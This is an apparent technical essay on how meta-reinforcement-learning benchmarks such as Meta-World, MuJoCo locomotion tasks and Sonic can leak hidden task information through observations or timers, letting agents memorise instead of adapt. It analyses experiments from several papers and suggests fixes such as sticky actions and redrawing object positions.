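AMAGO-2 shows how easily a task can leak through the observations even when its label is withheld. Grigsby and colleagues don't tell their agent which task family is active or how many there are, and they put all its experience into one shared store. This makes their setting stricter than many multi-task experiments. The visible objects can still reveal the family, which the setting was not meant to prevent.

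Najar and colleagues plotted the context representations that METTA formed and found that they cluster by family, with test families near related training families. Representations from the end of each trial were also strongly similar within families. This shows that the agent's memory contains information about the family, but not where that information came from, because an agent that recognised the family from the first observation would form similar clusters. Comparing representations from the first step, before any reward, would help to show whether the agent recognised the family from that observation or inferred it from later experience.

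### Ten or 45 families are few

When the agent faces a new goal in a family it has trained on, the objects still identify the family and the stored skill still works, so the score stays high. In the five held-out families, the agent can infer from the objects at most that something is new, and it has not learned the right response.

The same thing happened with new objects in pose prediction. If the objects identify every training family and the agent sees the goal, one reactive policy could in principle solve all of ML45's training tasks, and the agent would have little reason to learn from feedback. Testing on the held-out families would reveal this, which is a strength of the benchmark.

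The small number of families makes the problem worse. Grigsby and colleagues call it "not realistic" to expect an agent to learn to adapt to new families from 45 examples without further assumptions. McLean and colleagues also point to the "relatively few task classes" and recommend benchmarks that fill the gap between ML1's small variations and ML10's very different jobs. They added ML25, with 25 training families, and found that MAML performed about equally well whichever size they used. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer needed thousands of digit tasks before it could learn new ones. That number doesn't carry over to robot skills, since each family contains many tasks, but 45 families do look like few examples for learning a general way to understand new jobs.

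A low score on the training families may have a different cause. Grigsby and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in ML45 is optimising many objectives at once, because the multi-task benchmark MT50 is already hard when the agent has nothing to infer. Families that are harder to learn produce smaller returns early on, and the standard training losses give them less weight. Replacing these losses with classification losses, which depend much less on the size of the returns, raised success on the training families to more than twice the original RL² result for the same amount of experience. Because the change gave the agent no new information about the task, a better ML45 score can reflect better optimisation rather than better inference.

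METTA is the best argument against pessimism about training on 45 families. Najar and colleagues report more than 50% success on the held-out families of ML10 and ML45, and a lead over earlier methods of up to about 40 percentage points. Memorized skills alone would be unlikely to produce that, so something does transfer. It is harder to say how much of this is adaptation. Because the goal is visible, a general habit such as "grip the object and move it towards the goal" could work on some new families at the first attempt, especially since the designers picked training families that resemble the test families. Switching off METTA's training within episodes also had little effect on its ML10 test performance, but the ablated agent kept its summaries of earlier episodes and could still have adapted through those. Comparing the first episode with later ones on each held-out family, with and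 without the summaries, would show how much the agent adapted.

### Could the object's starting position stand in for the goal?

The third route concerns ML1 with the goal correctly masked. The task family is known and only the goal differs, so the type of object, such as a door or a drawer, can't leak anything, but the objects' positions might reveal information about the goal.

In the early version of Meta-World, starting positions could not vary while the goal stayed fixed. In *ML1 Tasks for Constant Goals*, a GitHub discussion copied by the developer-tools company Lightrun, a user wanted to keep the goal fixed within a task but change the starting positions at every reset. The code seemed to either change both at each reset or never change the starting positions. Ryan Julian, who also co-authored *Meta-World+*, answered on 22 January 2020 that ML1 did not randomize initial conditions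 but showed the agent 50 different goals in training.

If the starting position is constant and the goal is masked, the first observation is the same in every task, so it carries no information about the goal, as in the two-door game without the tint.

But Julian also mentioned that ML1 picked new goals each time a program created the benchmark, so a training run spread over several processes could accidentally show the agent far more than 50 goals. That would make memorization harder, but it would also mean some early results used more training tasks than the benchmark allows. In July 2020 another commenter reported that an API update had fixed the issue under discussion.

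The current documentation describes a different arrangement, with training tasks that correspond to 50 random initial object *and* goal positions. It doesn't specify whether the object returns to the same place at every reset within a task. The more natural reading is that it does, since a task defined by an object position and a goal position would keep both. The rest of this argument assumes that reading, and that nobody has added further randomness to the initial state. The leak is therefore inferred from the specification and has not been demonstrated.

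Suppose each training task has a different object position, and the designers drew the goal independently of it. The object's position then gives no information about the goal over the whole distribution of tasks, but it still identifies the task within the training set. With 50 equally likely tasks, the first observation removes all of the roughly 5.6 bits of uncertainty about which task it is. A reactive policy could learn a table that maps each of the 50 object positions to its goal, and would never need to search.

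A network could probably store such a table. Fifty points scattered at random over a square lie, on average, about 7% of the square's width from their nearest neighbour (0.5 divided by the square root of 50). The simulator gives positions as precise numbers, so gaps of that size should be easy to detect. The mapping from object to goal would be irregular, but it would have only fifty entries, and the networks in pose prediction stored a similar number.

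On a held-out task, the table should fail. The object starts in a new place, and the network answers with something based on nearby rows, which have nothing to do with the new goal. If it simply returns the goal g′ of the nearest training task, and g′ is independent of the true goal g but has the same distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-g'\rVert^2 \;=\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-\bar g\rVert^2,$$

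where ḡ is the average goal position. Its mean squared error is twice that of an agent that always heads for the middle. A network that blends several rows would do somewhat better, but it still couldn't find a goal that its table doesn't contain. This would be a training-only leak, so the held-out score would be accurate, though rough. If each of the ten held-out tasks either works or doesn't, one task moves the score by ten percentage points.

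The reward for reaching depends only on moving towards the goal. McLean and colleagues explain that the designers removed the parts of the reward for approaching and gripping an object. The *State Space* page nevertheless lists reaching among the families with an object. If that object has its own position in each task, reaching would be the clearest case of leakage, because the object would identify the task perfectly without being needed to complete it, like a random wall pattern in the two-door game.

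Agents may not learn such a table, because a wrong guess matters less here than in the two-door game, where it uses up an entire episode. An episode in the AMAGO experiments lasts 500 steps, and an agent that gets useful feedback on the way may need only a small part of that to find the goal. The table would still let it arrive earlier and collect more reward, so training should favour it slightly, other things being equal. But learning fifty arbitrary locations may be slower than learning to follow the reward. An agent might also use the table for a first guess and the reward to correct it, in which case it could recover from wrong guesses on held-out tasks.

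The fix is to keep the goal for the whole trial and draw a new object position at every reset, as the questioner in the 2020 discussion asked. The object's position would then give no information about the goal, even in training. Redrawing the pairs of object and goal positions during training would also work, like the random offsets in pose prediction. Applying either change to an already trained agent would also test for the leak. If success on the familiar goals fell when only the objects moved, and the new positions were no harder to handle, the agent had been using the object's position to look up the goal.

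### Success on the first attempt

The most suggestive evidence for a leak in Meta-World is how quickly agents succeed. Grigsby and colleagues trained AMAGO on a sample of ML1 families and found that success on held-out tasks levelled off within the first attempt, so they stopped giving the agent the ten attempts used in the original experiments. For ML10 and ML45, they report a preliminary finding that an agent with a short memory is "surprisingly capable" of identifying the task. One would expect both results if the observation revealed the task.

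Both also have a less suspicious explanation. Meta-World's rewards are dense: they change from step to step as the robot makes progress, so a few steps can give the agent earned evidence of where the goal is. Grigsby and colleagues give this explanation for ML1. An agent can use these rewards to find the goal well within 500 steps, so a flat curve across attempts is compatible with complete adaptation during the first attempt, as in Wind.

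AMAGO's early success on held-out tasks is also evidence against the lookup-table explanation, because a lookup table should fail on new pairs of object and goal. A persistent leak, such as a goal left unmasked by mistake, could explain the success, but Grigsby and colleagues describe the goal as masked.

They also varied how many past steps the agent could use. Training performance was nearly the same for every history length, while held-out success fell slightly for longer ones. They suspect overfitting to a small set of tasks. A lookup table alone wouldn't explain this pattern, because even an agent with a very short memory can see the object's starting position. Testing an agent that sees only the current observation, with no rewards, would be more informative. If it succeeded on the 50 training tasks and failed on the held-out ones, a lookup table would be the likely reason.

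Najar and colleagues' experiment on the pushing family is consistent with the dense-reward explanation. Switching off learning within the episode greatly reduced first-episode performance, but it should have had little effect if the current observation were enough to locate the goal. This is evidence that METTA's early success depends on what happens during the episode. It isn't conclusive, because the switch may have damaged other abilities of the network, and if the measurement used held-out goals, the result doesn't rule out a lookup table that works only in training.

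In ML10 and ML45, even a short memory includes several rewards, and their size may help the agent identify the task family, particularly with the older reward functions, whose scale varied widely. AMAGO's success on these benchmarks also depended heavily on whether the agent could normalize each family's rewards separately. Because the agent receives information about the objects and the rewards together, quick identification of the task doesn't show which of them it used.

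A version of ML1 with sparse rewards would make the explanations easier to tell apart. If the agent receives no reward until the object is at the goal, it has no legitimate way to know the goal in advance. If it still went straight to the goal on training tasks, that would suggest it had memorized starting positions. If it did so on held-out tasks, that would mean the observation still contains the goal in some form.

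## Locomotion tasks: velocity, mass and the first reward

Meta-World's rewards are too complicated for us to tell how much an agent learns from each reward. Much meta-RL research also uses simulated running and walking tasks, which have simpler rewards. In several of these tasks, anyone who knows the reward formula can calculate the hidden parameter from the first one or two rewards.

HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid has two legs and two arms. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019), which introduced PEARL, used six task families with bodies like these. In five of them, the hidden parameter affects only the reward. It is a direction of travel in three families, a target velocity for HalfCheetah in one, and a goal location for Ant in one. In the sixth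 family, the physical parameters of a walking body differ between tasks.

### From two rewards to one target

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, give the reward for the HalfCheetah velocity task as

$$r = -\lvert v - v_g\rvert - 0.05\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where v is the body's velocity, v_g the hidden target and a the action. The second term penalizes effort. The agent observes its velocity and knows its own action, so if it also receives the reward, it can work out how far it is from the target:

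$$d = \lvert v - v_g\rvert = -r - 0.05\,\lVert a\rVert^2.$$

The target must then be either v + d or v − d. Suppose the true target is 0.5 and the effort term costs 0.1 at each step:

| | Velocity | Reward | Distance d | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 or 0.5 |

Only 0.5 appears in both rows. The false candidate is 2v − v_g, so it changes whenever the velocity v changes, while the true candidate stays at v_g. Two steps are therefore enough to identify the true candidate, unless the body moves at exactly the same velocity in both.

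The first reward is often enough to identify the target. In Najar and colleagues' version of the task, the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the body moves at a velocity v between 0 and 1, the false candidate falls inside that range only when the target is below 2v, which happens with probability v. At a velocity of 0.3, the first reward therefore identifies the target in 70% of tasks.

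In practice, the candidates may be narrow bands rather than exact points. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page describes a reward based on the distance covered during a step. If HalfCheetah's reward works the same way, it uses the average velocity over the step, which differs slightly from the instantaneous velocity in the observation. A network also has to learn this subtraction from experience.

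The direction tasks are similar, with a reward equal to the velocity in the target direction minus an effort penalty. Ni and colleagues' HalfCheetah and Ant versions have only two tasks, forward and backward, so a single reward identifies the task as soon as the body moves either way. Their Humanoid version draws the direction from a full circle. One reward then gives the angle between the current motion and the target direction, but not which side the target is on, so two candidates again remain. The reward from a second step in a different direction shows which one is correct.

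### Lawful evidence, with little to explore

None of this is a leak, because the designers meant the agent to use the reward. The target velocity doesn't affect how the body moves, so the reward is the only factor in the belief formula that depends on it. If the body starts in a standard posture, the first observation should carry no information about the target, and the agent has to act before it receives any evidence. The Humanoid does start in a standard posture, with a little random noise added. If the environment redraws this noise at every reset, memorizing starting positions wouldn't help the agent identify the target.

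But in the velocity task the agent hardly has to choose its actions to gather evidence, because almost any movement provides it, and a step at the wrong speed is as informative as any other. Ni and colleagues also test agents on Semi-Circle, where the reward is 1 near a hidden goal and 0 everywhere else. There, a step in the wrong place rules out only a small area, so the agent needs a search plan.

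An agent has little to gain from exploring, as a rough calculation shows. If targets lie between 0 and 2, an episode lasts 100 steps, and we ignore effort and acceleration time, an agent that never learns the target does best by running at 1. It misses the target by 0.5 on average and loses 50 points per episode. An agent that aims for 1 during the first two steps and then runs at the target loses about 1 point. Using the rewards therefore saves about 49 points in the first episode, and remembering the target saves about 1 more in the next. Even that 1 point is probably an overestimate, since an agent that knew the target from the start would also have to accelerate from rest.

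The agent doesn't need to remember much within an episode either. As the body approaches the target speed, d shrinks and the two candidates merge, so the latest reward is enough to keep it there. The body's own speed also acts as a kind of memory. If the agent's network memory were erased mid-run, it could still keep its current speed, which is the right one if it had already found the target. This memory is lost when the episode ends and the body returns to rest.

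### What a flat curve means here

Najar and colleagues tested METTA on this task with 100-step episodes. Its returns were high from the first episode and stayed stable, which they interpret as a sign that METTA uses its memory to infer the target velocity quickly. They are probably right, because METTA receives the previous reward and action as input, and the calculation above predicts almost the same curve for perfect inference. As in ML1, a flat curve alone can't rule out that the observation reveals the target. The evidence for inference is therefore the task specification, which includes no obvious way for the observation to reveal the target velocity.

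The curve also can't show which part of METTA supplies the target speed, since from the second episode on it could be either the within-episode memory or the episode summaries. Najar and colleagues switched off these parts in Meta-World and in a maze, but not on HalfCheetah. Plotting the speed error at each step of the first episode would be more useful than plotting returns by episode. If the error began to shrink towards the right target only after the first rewards arrived, that would be good evidence of inference.

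A score that rises between episodes can also be misleading. PEARL keeps the same guess for a whole episode, and Rakelly and colleagues report its score only after two episodes of experience. Each episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent may take hundreds of steps to find a target that two steps could have revealed. Any improvement between episodes would then reflect when PEARL updates its guess, not how hard the target is to find.

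Najar and colleagues' maze gives a reward only at the goal, so flat performance there means something different from flat performance in the velocity task. They measured how much the cells an agent visited in one episode overlapped with those it visited in the next. For TrMRL, an earlier transformer-based agent, the overlap was 1.00, meaning it visited the same cells again. For METTA, it was 0.79. METTA took 195 steps on average to reach the goal or run out of time, while TrMRL took 373. Repeating a route makes sense once it has led to the goal, but TrMRL succeeded much less often than METTA, so much of its repetition was probably wasted. The velocity task could hardly reveal this weakness, because an agent there can find the target again at the start of every episode.

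The maze could also have the training-only leak suspected in ML1 if each task keeps its start position, because both starts and goals differ between tasks. But a 7×7 maze has at most 49 cells, so with 100 training tasks a start position would usually narrow down the goal rather than determine it.

### Agents with and without context

An agent that sees only the body's state should fail on these tasks if the state doesn't reveal the hidden parameter. Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Q-Learning*, ran this comparison on four of the locomotion families. They used TD3, a standard RL algorithm, and trained it simply to maximize its average reward over all the training tasks. With only the current state as input, it failed to learn. They then added a context, which a recurrent network computed from past states, actions and rewards, and left everything else the same. The returns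 on new tasks became comparable to PEARL's. (They show these results as curves, without a table of scores.)

The failure of the state-only agent is the best evidence against a leak in these four families. Poor optimization is an unlikely explanation, since the same algorithm learned well with context. The context agent adapts in the sense used here, because its recurrent network takes the rewards of the current trial as input. Fakoor and colleagues describe it as working "without any adaptation", by which they mean that its weights don't change on a new task.

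They concluded instead from the result that the training and test tasks are quite similar and that the benchmarks may be insufficient for evaluating meta-RL algorithms. The velocity calculation supports this conclusion. If two rewards are enough to identify the task, a small recurrent network can do as well as an elaborate inference method. According to Ni and colleagues, Fakoor and colleagues' agent used a history of only 10 to 25 steps.

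A longer history may still help somewhat. When Ni and colleagues lengthened their own agent's history from 64 steps to 400, its return on the velocity task rose from −85.2 to −74.6. That gain is about the size of the spread across four training runs (11.1), so it is weak evidence that the agent needed more information about the target.

For the direction tasks, the reward formula limits what a memoryless agent can earn. If forward and backward are equally likely and the agent sees neither the direction nor any reward, its motion can't depend on the task, so any reward it earns for running in one task is cancelled by an equal loss in the other. Its average return is therefore at most 0, which it reaches only if it exerts no effort. Ni and colleagues' recurrent agent averaged 4,189 on the HalfCheetah version. A memoryless agent that reliably scored above 0 would prove that the direction had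 leaked. Few benchmarks have a known limit on what a reactive policy can score without a leak.

High scores are still weak evidence that an agent can infer tasks, since the hidden parameter is a single bit. There are also only two tasks, which leaves none to hold out for testing. Even differences between methods may come from something other than task inference. Ni and colleagues' agent matched or beat specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments, but lost to variBAD, which trains a separate network to infer the task, on the Ant and Humanoid direction tasks. They point out that the kind of RL algorithm they used also did worse on these bodies when it could see the direction, so the gap probably reflects how well each agent learned to walk.

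Fakoor and colleagues made the velocity task harder by testing on faster targets than those used in training. In the harder of two versions, the training targets lay between 0 and 1.5 and the test targets between 2.5 and 3. Their full method, which also updates its weights using data from the new task, clearly beat PEARL. The formula for finding the target works at any speed, but neither agent had trained at those speeds, and a network may not apply the formula correctly outside its training range. The test therefore requires both inferring the target and learning to run faster.

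Researchers still use the original kind of velocity task, and Najar and colleagues reported results on it in 2026. They also added a sparse-reward maze, a step towards the better benchmarks that Fakoor and colleagues called for in 2019.

### Mass and friction

When the hidden parameter is physical, the evidence comes from how the body moves. Consider a block of mass m sliding over a floor with friction coefficient μ. If the agent pushes it forward with force F, its acceleration is

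$$\alpha = \frac{F}{m} - \mu g,$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One push leaves many combinations of mass and friction possible. Two pushes of different strength, F₁ and F₂, give 1/m = (α₁ − α₂)/(F₁ − F₂), and the friction follows. A legged body is harder to work out, because it has many parts and friction matters only while a foot is on the ground. But the principle is the same, and this evidence is lawful too.

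Ni and colleagues tested their agent on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah bodies whose density and friction varied between tasks. The version that did best overall received a history of observations, without past actions or rewards. On HalfCheetah it averaged 2,278, and 1,587 on the worst tenth of the tasks. It also beat an oracle, a memoryless policy that could see the hidden parameters. An oracle should set an upper bound, and Ni and colleagues suspect that theirs fell short because they hadn't tuned its settings separately. An agent that can observe the body's mass therefore won't necessarily score suspiciously well.

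### When the state vector contains the mass

Besides positions and velocities, the Humanoid's default observation in version 5 includes 130 numbers for the mass and inertia of the body parts, ten for each of 13 parts, according to the Farama Foundation. *Humanoid V1*, a wiki page about the first version, already lists such a block. EnvPool, a library for running many environments in parallel, also lists one in the older 376-number format.

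| Part of the observation | Older format | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities | 45 | 45 |
| Mass and inertia of the body parts | 140 | 130 |
| Velocities of the body parts | 84 | 78 |
| Actuator forces | 23 | 17 |
| External forces on the body parts | 84 | 78 |
| Total | 376 | 348 |

Version 5 is shorter because it leaves out entries that were always zero. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* describes a related task in which the body has to stand up and the observation includes the same 130 mass and inertia numbers. Hopper doesn't have this problem because its 11 observation numbers are five positions and six velocities, according to EnvPool.

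In the ordinary Humanoid task, the masses never change, so these entries are harmless. But if a researcher randomized the masses to test whether an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar body, the simulator would put the new masses into the state vector, and the agent could read them before its first action. The leak would persist in the test tasks, because the entries are just as accurate for a new body. A memoryless agent would in effect become the oracle in Ni and colleagues' comparison. If it did as well as an agent with memory, the researcher might wrongly conclude that adapting to a new body doesn't require memory.

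The documentation implies this leak, but none of the experiments described here demonstrates it. Rakelly et al. and Ni et al. avoid it, intentionally or not, because their Humanoid tasks vary only the direction, and they randomize physical parameters only on other bodies. Randomizing the Humanoid's friction alone wouldn't cause this leak, since the block contains no friction coefficients.

Version 5 has a setting that removes the whole block. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* uses it in an example with a different humanoid robot, because that robot doesn't need these observations. In older versions, a researcher would have to remove the entries by hand. Deleting only the 13 masses would not be enough, because a part's inertia is proportional to its mass if its shape stays the same.

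The external forces may still reveal the mass, because when the body stands still, the upward forces on its feet add up to its weight. The agent arguably earns this evidence, since it has to stand first, but the forces make the inference much easier than the designer may have intended. The Farama Foundation warns that in version 3 and earlier, some releases of the simulator's Python interface always reported contact forces of zero, so whether the same experiment reveals the body's weight could depend on which release is installed.

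## Sonic the Hedgehog: an on-screen timer as a guide to the level

If the Humanoid's masses varied, its state vector would contain the hidden parameter itself. In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, agents have come to rely on a less direct cue, the on-screen timer. The timer isn't a leak in the strict sense, because it marks progress through an episode, which isn't a parameter that the designers asked agents to infer. But agents can use it instead of perceiving the level, much as they can use a leaked parameter instead of inferring the task.

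Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a benchmark from three Sonic games, in which the player runs and jumps through side-scrolling levels. Each level is an act within a zone, and each zone has its own textures and objects. Most zones have several acts, which share these but differ in layout. The benchmark has 47 training levels and 11 test levels. The test levels come from zones with more than one act, so they mostly look familiar but have new layouts.

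The agent sees the screen and chooses buttons about 15 times a second. Its reward is proportional to how far right it has moved, up to 9,000 at the end of the level. It also gets a bonus for finishing, which starts at 1,000 and shrinks to zero over 4,500 steps (about five minutes), the time limit for an episode.

Nichol and colleagues let agents keep learning for a million steps on each test level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used a stricter test in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on the 47 levels until its reward reached 5,000, then measured its reward on the 11 unseen levels without further learning.

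### Three tests of the scoreboard

Song and colleagues first looked at saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. The maps highlighted the timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the agent progresses, because the timer counts up and the scenery slides backwards.

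The maps are evidence that the policy's output depends on those pixels, but they don't show what the agent uses the timer for or whether it would play worse without it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) demonstrates similar limits in the Atari game Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to look up memorized actions. The paper tested this by altering the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, while the saliency maps stayed nearly the same. The agent did depend on the score, but the maps didn't show how large the effect was. The paper also collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

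Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000. This means it got more than halfway through the training levels, on average, without seeing the ground or the enemies. The result doesn't show that an agent that sees the whole screen plays the same way, since using the view of the level may be easier.

The result is also puzzling if the scoreboard showed only a clock. Ten seconds into an episode, a clock has the same reading in all 47 levels. A reactive policy that sees only the clock would have to press the buttons with the same probabilities in every level, and it seems unlikely that one schedule would work so well on 47 layouts. The first version of the paper describes the input as the scoreboard, whereas the published version (2020) describes it as the timer. In the Sonic games, the same corner of the screen also shows the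 score and the number of rings collected, which depend on what has happened in the level. If the agent saw these too, it could soon have used them to tell levels apart. In that case, the experiment shows that the scoreboard is enough to reach 5,000, but it doesn't show that a clock alone would be enough.

In the remaining experiment, Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle. They did this with two image-processing networks, NatureCNN and IMPALA:

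| Mean reward on unseen levels | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 |

The standard deviation between runs was 40. Even with three runs behind each mean, the standard error of a difference would be about 33, so both gains are probably real. Of the experiments, only this one links the scoreboard to worse performance on new levels. But it can't separate the effect of the clock from that of the rest of the scoreboard, and it lacks a control, such as a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the screen.

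The gains are also small. Agents that earned 5,000 in training still earned only about 1,200 on new levels, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because the test episodes began from several positions within each level. Most of the failure must have other causes, such as the background scenery, which stayed visible, or the small number of training levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes the failure to the number of levels and adds that agents generalized so poorly on Sonic that progress was hard to measure.

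### Why a clock can replace the screen

Suppose a level always starts in the same state s₀ and is deterministic, so that each state and action lead to exactly one next state. An agent with a fixed rule π for choosing actions then passes through the same states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in every episode. Now define a second policy that reads only the clock:

$$\mu(t) = \pi(s_t).$$

In a single deterministic level, an agent that sees only a precise clock can earn exactly the same reward as one that sees the whole screen, because it can press the same buttons at the same moments.

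To replay memorized actions across many levels, an agent needs both the timer and something that identifies the level. Textures can narrow the level down to a zone. Combining textures with the timer works only in training, because in a test level from a familiar zone, the agent may repeat actions it memorized for a different layout.

Any feature that changes steadily with time can take the place of the timer, including a step counter in the observation, a fuel gauge or a rising score. Some agents can also track time without such a feature, even when the on-screen timer is blacked out, because a recurrent network can learn to count its steps and a transformer usually receives the position of each step in its input sequence.

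In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues studied the same problem in Atari 2600 games, almost all of which are deterministic in the standard research platform. They tested an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, repeats the best one so far and occasionally tries a random action. They cite an earlier evaluation in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

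Their remedy is sticky actions. At each time step, the game ignores the agent's chosen action a_t with probability ς and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

They recommend ς = 0.25. A memorized sequence with ten changes of action then has a 0.75¹⁰ chance, or about 6%, of running exactly on time. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a delay, whereas one that replays a sequence can't. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a standard deep RL algorithm:

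| Average score | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute, which relied on exact repetition, lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score barely changed. The Brute had achieved the best scores in the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders.

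*Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for RL research, reports that sticky actions usually lower scores, but that the better of two learning algorithms stayed ahead. An older way to add randomness was to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. The game is still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. *First return, then explore* (2020) similarly notes that with only 30 possible starting states, memorization is harder "but still possible". Its agent faced sticky actions and random starts together.

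### What sticky actions leave open

The Sonic benchmark already requires a mild form of sticky actions. Each action lasts four frames, and with probability 0.25 it starts one frame (a sixtieth of a second) late. Nichol and colleagues included this randomness because simple scripts often solve deterministic games.

JERK, a scripted algorithm that ignores the screen, still did fairly well. It explores by a simple rule, keeps a running average of the reward from each action sequence, and replays the best sequences more and more often. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels, while PPO, a standard RL algorithm that learned each level from scratch, averaged 1,489. Pretraining PPO on the 47 training levels raised its score to 3,128, so JERK was far from the best method. But its result shows that small delays don't stop an agent from benefiting from a memorized action sequence.

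JERK probably worked where the Brute failed because it doesn't need to execute its plans exactly. The Brute looks up its next action by the full history of actions and observations, so an unexpected observation can lead to a part of the tree it has hardly explored. In Sonic, a long run to the right with some well-placed jumps earns reward even if a few jumps come slightly late. Sticky actions disrupt precise timing much more than a rough schedule, and a timer that counts whole seconds could only support a rough schedule anyway.

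They also don't change the observations, so the timer stays on the screen and the scenery still moves as the agent progresses. If Song and colleagues kept the benchmark's required setting, their agents learned from the scoreboard despite it.

### Levels that differ only in appearance

Song and colleagues call the general problem observational overfitting, which they define as overfitting to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. In their model, the underlying state s, such as the positions of the player and the enemies, reaches the agent as

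$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function f produces features that are the same in every level, such as the characters and items. g_θ produces features specific to level θ, such as its background, and h combines the two into one image. The rules, the rewards and the best action in each state are the same in all levels, so an agent that reads the state from f(s) does not need to know θ. In training, though, the agent can also read the state from g_θ(s), which fails in a new level because the same state produces a different background.

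Song and colleagues suggest that the scoreboard may count as part of g_θ. It doesn't fit perfectly, because the digits look the same in every level, while the right action at a given time differs between levels. Sonic levels also differ in layout, which the model leaves out.

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) argues instead that all levels of a game belong to a single MDP and that each level covers a different part of it. If so, the levels have no hidden task parameter, and relying on the timer is ordinary overfitting. That seems a reasonable description of Sonic, where the screen shows most of what the agent needs for its next move, but it would not fit Wind, where identical first observations require opposite actions.

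Their remedy randomly swaps neighbouring values inside the network during training, so that the exact position of a feature matters less. They tested it on Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games. The swapping might do little against a timer, because the digits change with time wherever they appear.

Song and colleagues also studied the model in the linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem simple enough to analyze exactly. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The best action is a fixed matrix P times the state s. The agent observes only 100 signal numbers, W_c s, and 1,000 noise numbers, W_θ s. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each one. The noise numbers therefore contain the full state, but its encoding changes from level to level.

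Both matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so multiplying by the transpose recovers the state. Consider a policy that takes a share α of its action from the signal and the rest from the noise:

$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps.$$

In a single training level, every value of α gives the same actions and cost, so the training score doesn't favor the signal over the noise. In a new level, the noise term uses the wrong code, and only α = 1 is still correct. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version that gradient descent can't remove the noise component, so performance on new levels must be worse. If the weights start at zero in that version, training on one level ends at α = ½, where the agent relies equally on the noise and the signal.

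In experiments on the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so ten times as many would make the gap about three times as large. Adding linear layers to the policy shrank the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single layer can. Song and colleagues conclude that the extra layers steer training towards simpler policies. Penalizing the weights applied to the noise also helped, much as Yin and colleagues' penalty helped with the amplitude code in the sine-wave experiment.

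In a counterpart to the scoreboard-only experiment, image networks saw only the output of g_θ. NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorize two but not five. A larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorize even two, although it had the most parameters, so size alone is a poor predictor of how much a network will memorize. This ranking doesn't fully match the Sonic results, where blacking out the scoreboard helped IMPALA at least as much as NatureCNN.

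### When an agent should know the time

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) makes a good argument for showing agents the time. If an episode always ends after T steps, the time remaining is part of the environment's state. An agent that can't see the time remaining can't distinguish situations that differ only in that respect, so the problem becomes partially observable.

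Pardo and colleagues' simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent without a clock can't learn this, so its best option is to stay in A. They also added the remaining time to the input of PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, and its performance and stability improved on several of them. The one-legged Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

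Sonic has a fixed time limit and a bonus that shrinks with time, so the argument applies there too. For most of an episode, the best action is to get to the end of the level as fast as possible, and the time left hardly affects it until the deadline is near. Nichol and colleagues describe part of one level where the player first has to go back to the left, and it takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds to benefit from the detour, so it isn't worth starting with ten seconds left. The timer therefore has a legitimate use in Sonic, but agents improved when the scoreboard was blacked out, which suggests that hiding the timer did them little harm.

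A designer can keep this use of the timer and still make memorized schedules harder to follow. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is a sufficient input only if the time limit never varies. If the designer draws a new limit for each episode and shows only the time remaining, a reactive policy receives the time left but can't work out how many steps it has taken. An agent with memory could still count its steps, so the designer would also need sticky actions or varied starting positions.

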